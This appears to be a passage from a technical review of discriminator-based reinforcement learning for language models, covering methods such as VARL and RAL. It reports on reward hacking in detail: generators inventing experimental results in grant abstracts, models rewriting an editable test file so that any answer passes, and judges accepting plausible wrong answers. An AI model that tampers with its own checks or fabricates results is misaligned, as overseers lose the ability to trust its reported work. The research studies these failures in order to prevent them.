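The reward encourages the generator to make up results. Suppose 80% of real abstracts mention preliminary results, but 30% of generated ones do. If nothing else distinguishes them, mentioning results adds 0.98 to an ideal discriminator's log-odds, and leaving them out subtracts 1.25. A generator given only the title can get the higher score only by making results up. The discriminator can reject findings that are implausible or don't fit the title, but it cannot determine whether anyone did the experiment.

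Resembling a correct answer guarantees truth only under certain conditions. In multiplication, each question has only one correct answer, the reference always gives it, and the discriminator can learn to recognize other answers as wrong. When the task is to write an abstract for a grant title, many abstracts could fit the same title, and whether one is true depends mostly on facts that are not in the text.

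*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured how far plausibility can diverge from correctness when a judge has no reference answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered GSM8K problems with its reasoning suppressed, judged its own answers, and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Even when judges from three model families all had to accept an answer, they accepted 55% of the wrong ones. The gap between acceptance and accuracy was much smaller when the model could reason and got most answers right.

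Unlike RAL's discriminator, Zhou's judge wasn't trained on reference answers, so the result doesn't predict what RAL would do on the same problems. It is closer to the grant experiment, where the reference texts don't determine whether a new claim is true. The most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it had to assess, which cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. RARO's discriminator also needed to reason before it could judge mathematics. But reasoning alone can't establish what happened in a laboratory. Bou and colleagues propose giving real results to both the generator and the discriminator, which would let the discriminator penalize an abstract that contradicts them.

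## Discriminators combined with a verifier or another reward, 2025–2026

RARO and RAL use a discriminator in place of a verifier. When a task already has a verifier, or some other reward for its main goal, a discriminator can have the narrower job of keeping the output close to the reference text in ways that the main reward does not measure. For example, a bug fix can pass every test and still be of little use to a programmer if it replaces the whole program with unfamiliar code.

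### Multiplying the two scores

Damani and colleagues introduced VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning) in *Right in the Right Way*. The generator's reward for a text x is

R(x) = v(x) · D(φ(x))

Here v(x) is 1 if the text passes the verifier and 0 otherwise. The function φ selects the part of the text that is given to the discriminator, such as the final code without the reasoning, and D is the discriminator's probability that this part comes from a reference text. The reward is zero for a wrong answer, however natural it looks, and increases for correct answers that resemble human work.

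The discriminator's score affects the reward only when an answer passes the verifier, so Damani and colleagues trained the discriminator only on passing answers. Otherwise it could succeed by detecting wrong answers, which the verifier already does.

The average reward is the pass rate multiplied by the average score of the passing answers, so the score has to be positive for a higher pass rate to increase the reward. Suppose texts A and B from the first section's example are both correct, and the generator's passing answers are 20% A and 80% B. With log-odds as the score, the passing answers average −0.83, so the average reward would be −0.42 if half of all answers passed and −0.83 if all did. The generator could then increase its reward by giving more wrong answers. With D as the score, the same increase in the pass rate would raise the average reward from 0.16 to 0.32.

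The score should also have an upper limit, as D does at 1. The square root of the odds is always positive but has no upper limit. It reaches 32 when D is 0.999, so a few texts could dominate an update.

If p is the distribution of reference texts and q that of the passing answers, an ideal discriminator's average score is

Σ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)) = ½ − ¼ Σ (p(x) − q(x))² / (p(x) + q(x))

The sum on the right is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is 0 when the distributions match and 2 when they do not overlap. In the example it is 0.72, which gives the average score of 0.32. The identity describes the size of the reward but not the exact direction of the updates. A policy gradient treats the discriminator as fixed, so a small step on D reduces KL(p ‖ m), where m is the average of p and q. This divergence is also zero only when p and q match.

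The discriminator starts from the same model as the generator and trains alone for 20 steps. After that, half of the generated examples it trains on are recent and half are a random sample of all earlier passing answers. It skips its update whenever its accuracy on the latest batch is 80% or more.

### Bug fixes and stories

For bug fixing, Damani and colleagues used 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming competitions, each with a human fix. VARL raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 50% to 65% while keeping its edits about as small as human ones. Training on the verifier alone reached similar accuracy, but the model usually rewrote the program despite instructions not to.

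One faulty program stored the result of a sorting command that returns nothing, and used ^ for powers where Python requires **. A model fine-tuned on the human fixes corrected only the second error. The verifier-trained model replaced the whole program with a new function, which was also wrong. VARL's model corrected both errors and left the rest unchanged.

In the story experiment, the verifier was a language model that compared each generated story with a human story for the same prompt. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, judged the final results. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the verifier's verdicts alone did slightly better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. About 30% were overwritten, while almost none of the human or VARL stories were.

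### A test file the model can edit

The third experiment used a verifier that the generator could cheat. Bou and colleagues took the programming task for this RAL experiment from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The model returns the test file along with its arithmetic expression, so it can pass by changing the test to accept anything. Checking the expression against the original test shows exactly when a model has cheated.

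Khalifa and colleagues found that only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained directly on the test result. They also tried fine-tuning models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before this training. Only 1.2% of those solutions cheated, but a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model ended up cheating on 96% of problems. The usual precaution, keeping only solutions that pass the test, did not help because the cheating solutions passed too.

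Damani and colleagues made the task harder by using reference solutions, 10% of which cheated. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on these solutions, then compared VARL with verifier training at three KL penalty strengths (β = 0, 0.001 and 0.01). The verifier-trained models cheated more than 96% of the time at every setting, while the VARL-trained model cheated 1% of the time. The VARL-trained model's true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, close to that of a model trained on the original test.

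They attribute the KL penalty's failure to its comparison of individual tokens, since a cheating answer can reuse most of the tokens in an honest one. But the penalties they tried were also small. If the starting model cheats in 1% of its answers, a model that always cheats in the same ways incurs a penalty of β · log 100. This is 0.046 at the largest β they tried, while the reward can rise by almost 1. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about much stronger penalties in this task. In the story experiment, however, a larger penalty limited the gain in win rate, and the stories were still less like human ones than VARL's.

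VARL's cheating rate rose briefly around step 30 and then fell back, as it would with an ideal discriminator. If 90% of the generator's passing answers cheat, 10% of the reference solutions do, and nothing else distinguishes them, a cheating answer scores 0.10 and an honest one 0.90. But if the generator's cheating rate fell below the reference solutions' 10%, a cheating answer would score above 0.5. An ideal discriminator would therefore let cheating return to at least 10%, so the theory doesn't explain a rate as low as 1%.

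### Product or sum

The rewards can also be added, as v(x) + D(φ(x)). Damani and colleagues found that adding them made little difference in bug fixing, where small edits also tend to be correct, but worked much worse on Countdown-Code. The table illustrates why with invented discriminator scores.

| Answer | Verifier | D | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
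| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Cheating, and detected | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

If a model cannot solve a problem and cheats, it gains 0.45 with the sum even when the discriminator detects the cheating, but only 0.05 with the product. This protection also depends on leaving out GRPO's usual division by the spread of the rewards, as VARL does. Otherwise, if one answer cheated and the rest failed, the 0.05 would count as much as a reward of 1.

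When every answer to a problem is wrong, multiplying the discriminator's score by the verifier's reward makes all the rewards zero, so the generator learns nothing from that problem, just as with a verifier alone. Adding the two would still favor the answers that most resemble the reference text.

### Choosing what the discriminator sees

When VARL's discriminator read complete stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short during training. Damani and colleagues then had another language model summarize each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality in a few sentences, and showed the discriminator only these summaries. Training became steadier, and the first judge's reward was higher. The discriminator could no longer rely on length, but it also couldn't correct faults that the summaries left out.

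*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* restricts the discriminator much further, to eight numbers per answer: another language model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the answer's length, and its mix of topics. The reference texts were 4,000 GPT-5.1 answers written for either adults or children. After fine-tuning on them, a 3-billion-parameter model won 79.0% of comparisons with its original version, excluding ties. Further training on the discriminator's score raised this to 85.8%, while training directly on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores lowered it to 73.8%.

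Both kinds of training used the same two scores. The direct reward always favors higher scores, while the discriminator favors the combinations of scores, length and topics typical of reference answers. The advantage appeared only when training started from a fine-tuned model. Starting from the original model, both methods reached about 72%.

### Live musical accompaniment

Text is not the only kind of sequence for which this combination has worked. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a small transformer to play chords along with a live melody. The model has to choose each chord before it hears the melody note that goes with it. A reward for harmony taught it to repeat a few safe chords. Wu and colleagues therefore added a discriminator that compares its chord sequences with those in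 existing songs. The total reward is

harmony reward − penalties for breaking musical rules − log(1 − D)

To keep the discriminator from becoming too strong, they updated it once every five generator updates for the first 200 steps. After that, they updated it only when its reward term averaged above 1 over the last three steps, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63. The discriminator received only 67 rounds of updates in 1,000 steps.

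In the table, harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the chord, and variety estimates the number of distinct chord patterns. The melodies come from songs the model was not trained on.

| Training | Harmony | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Other rewards, without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| All rewards | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Chords in the original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

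The discriminator restored most of the lost variety without reducing harmony, but it could not replace the other rewards. When Wu and colleagues removed the rule penalties, the model exploited the remaining rewards by producing invalid chord sequences. Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony to 0.456.

Giving the discriminator the melody as well as the chords also made the results worse, lowering harmony to 0.467 and variety to 23.5. Wu and colleagues suspect that the discriminator memorized pairs of melodies and chords from the training songs. It didn't need the melody, because the harmony reward already measured whether the chords fit it. In image captioning, the discriminator needed the image as input because no other reward measured whether the caption matched it.

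Twelve experienced musicians played with three versions of the system. They rated the one with the discriminator significantly higher than an earlier harmony-trained system on speed of adaptation and their own sense of control. One said the earlier system "just keeps giving me the same two chords". Unlike the comparison in the table, this one doesn't isolate the discriminator, because the new system also trained on more songs and had an entropy bonus.

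### Scoring steps of reasoning

A discriminator can also supplement a verifier by judging the reasoning that leads to an answer. In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) divide solutions to mathematics problems into slices of up to about 320 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter discriminator scores each slice 1 if its logic is sound and 0 if not. The 7-billion-parameter generator's reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. Because the two parts are added, solutions with wrong answers can still receive different rewards, and the generator can learn from those differences.

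The discriminator first trains on judgments by o4-mini. It then receives one reward for distinguishing generated slices from reference slices and another for giving scores that match whether the final answer was correct. The table shows accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.0% |
| Verifier only | 56.3% |
| Verifier and an ordinary fixed critic | 56.7% |
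| Verifier and the fixed discriminator | 58.6% |
| Verifier and a discriminator updated for agreement with answers | 59.4% |
| Verifier and a discriminator updated to recognize reference slices | 60.2% |
| Verifier and a discriminator updated for both | 61.3% |

A discriminator kept fixed during the generator's training produced nearly half of the gain over the verifier alone, and updating the discriminator produced the rest. The figures average 30 runs, but the competition has only 30 problems, so the full five-point gain amounts to one and a half problems. The pattern was almost the same on the 2025 competition, where the score rose from 40.7% with the verifier alone to 44.3% with the full method.

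### Can the discriminator raise accuracy by itself?

Damani and colleagues also trained generators on the discriminator's score alone. In bug fixing and Countdown-Code, the edits stayed small and cheating stayed rare, but accuracy hardly improved. They attribute this to human fixes showing directly how small an edit should be, but only indirectly what makes it correct. Yet RAL matched a verifier on Countdown-Code using only the discriminator's score as a reward.

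Bou and colleagues emphasize the size of the discriminator. VARL's was the same size as its generator, while RAL's best result on this task came from one almost 19 times larger than its generator. But size can't fully explain the difference in results. With a discriminator the same size as its generator, at 1.7 billion parameters, RAL still reached an average reward of 0.718. Well-formed wrong answers earned 0.2 in this test, so the generator must have passed on at least 65% of problems. VARL used a larger discriminator, with 3 billion parameters, and its accuracy stayed near the starting point of 20%. However, RAL's generator was a newer reasoning model and may have started with higher accuracy.

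The difference in training length is even greater. VARL made one pass over 15,000 problems, or about 117 updates of 128 problems each. RAL's largest discriminator overtook the verifier after 4,000 updates of 64 problems each, or about 17 passes over a dataset of the same size. The generators had the same learning rate. VARL improved greatly with a verifier in its 117 updates, but a discriminator must learn to distinguish correct expressions from wrong ones before its score can help train the generator to solve the problems.

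RAL's discriminator also had an easier task than VARL's. Besides the rules in its instructions, it received only the expression and a note on whether the test file had changed. VARL's discriminator received both complete files, and a tenth of its reference solutions were cheats. Bug fixes are even harder to judge, because the discriminator has to work out what the program will do on every test. Bou and colleagues did not try RAL on bug fixing.

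Liu and colleagues provide further evidence that a discriminator does not need to be large. Theirs was much smaller than the generator, although, unlike VARL's, it had already learned from o4-mini to recognize sound reasoning. In one run, they stopped each solution after three slices and used only the discriminator's scores. Accuracy reached 57.7% after 6 hours of training, compared with 56.3% after 16 hours with the verifier.

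Short training is therefore a likely reason that VARL failed on Countdown-Code without a verifier, and the less informative input probably contributed. Neither group varied training length while keeping VARL's discriminator and data the same. Running VARL's discriminator-only version for several thousand updates would directly test whether short training was a cause.
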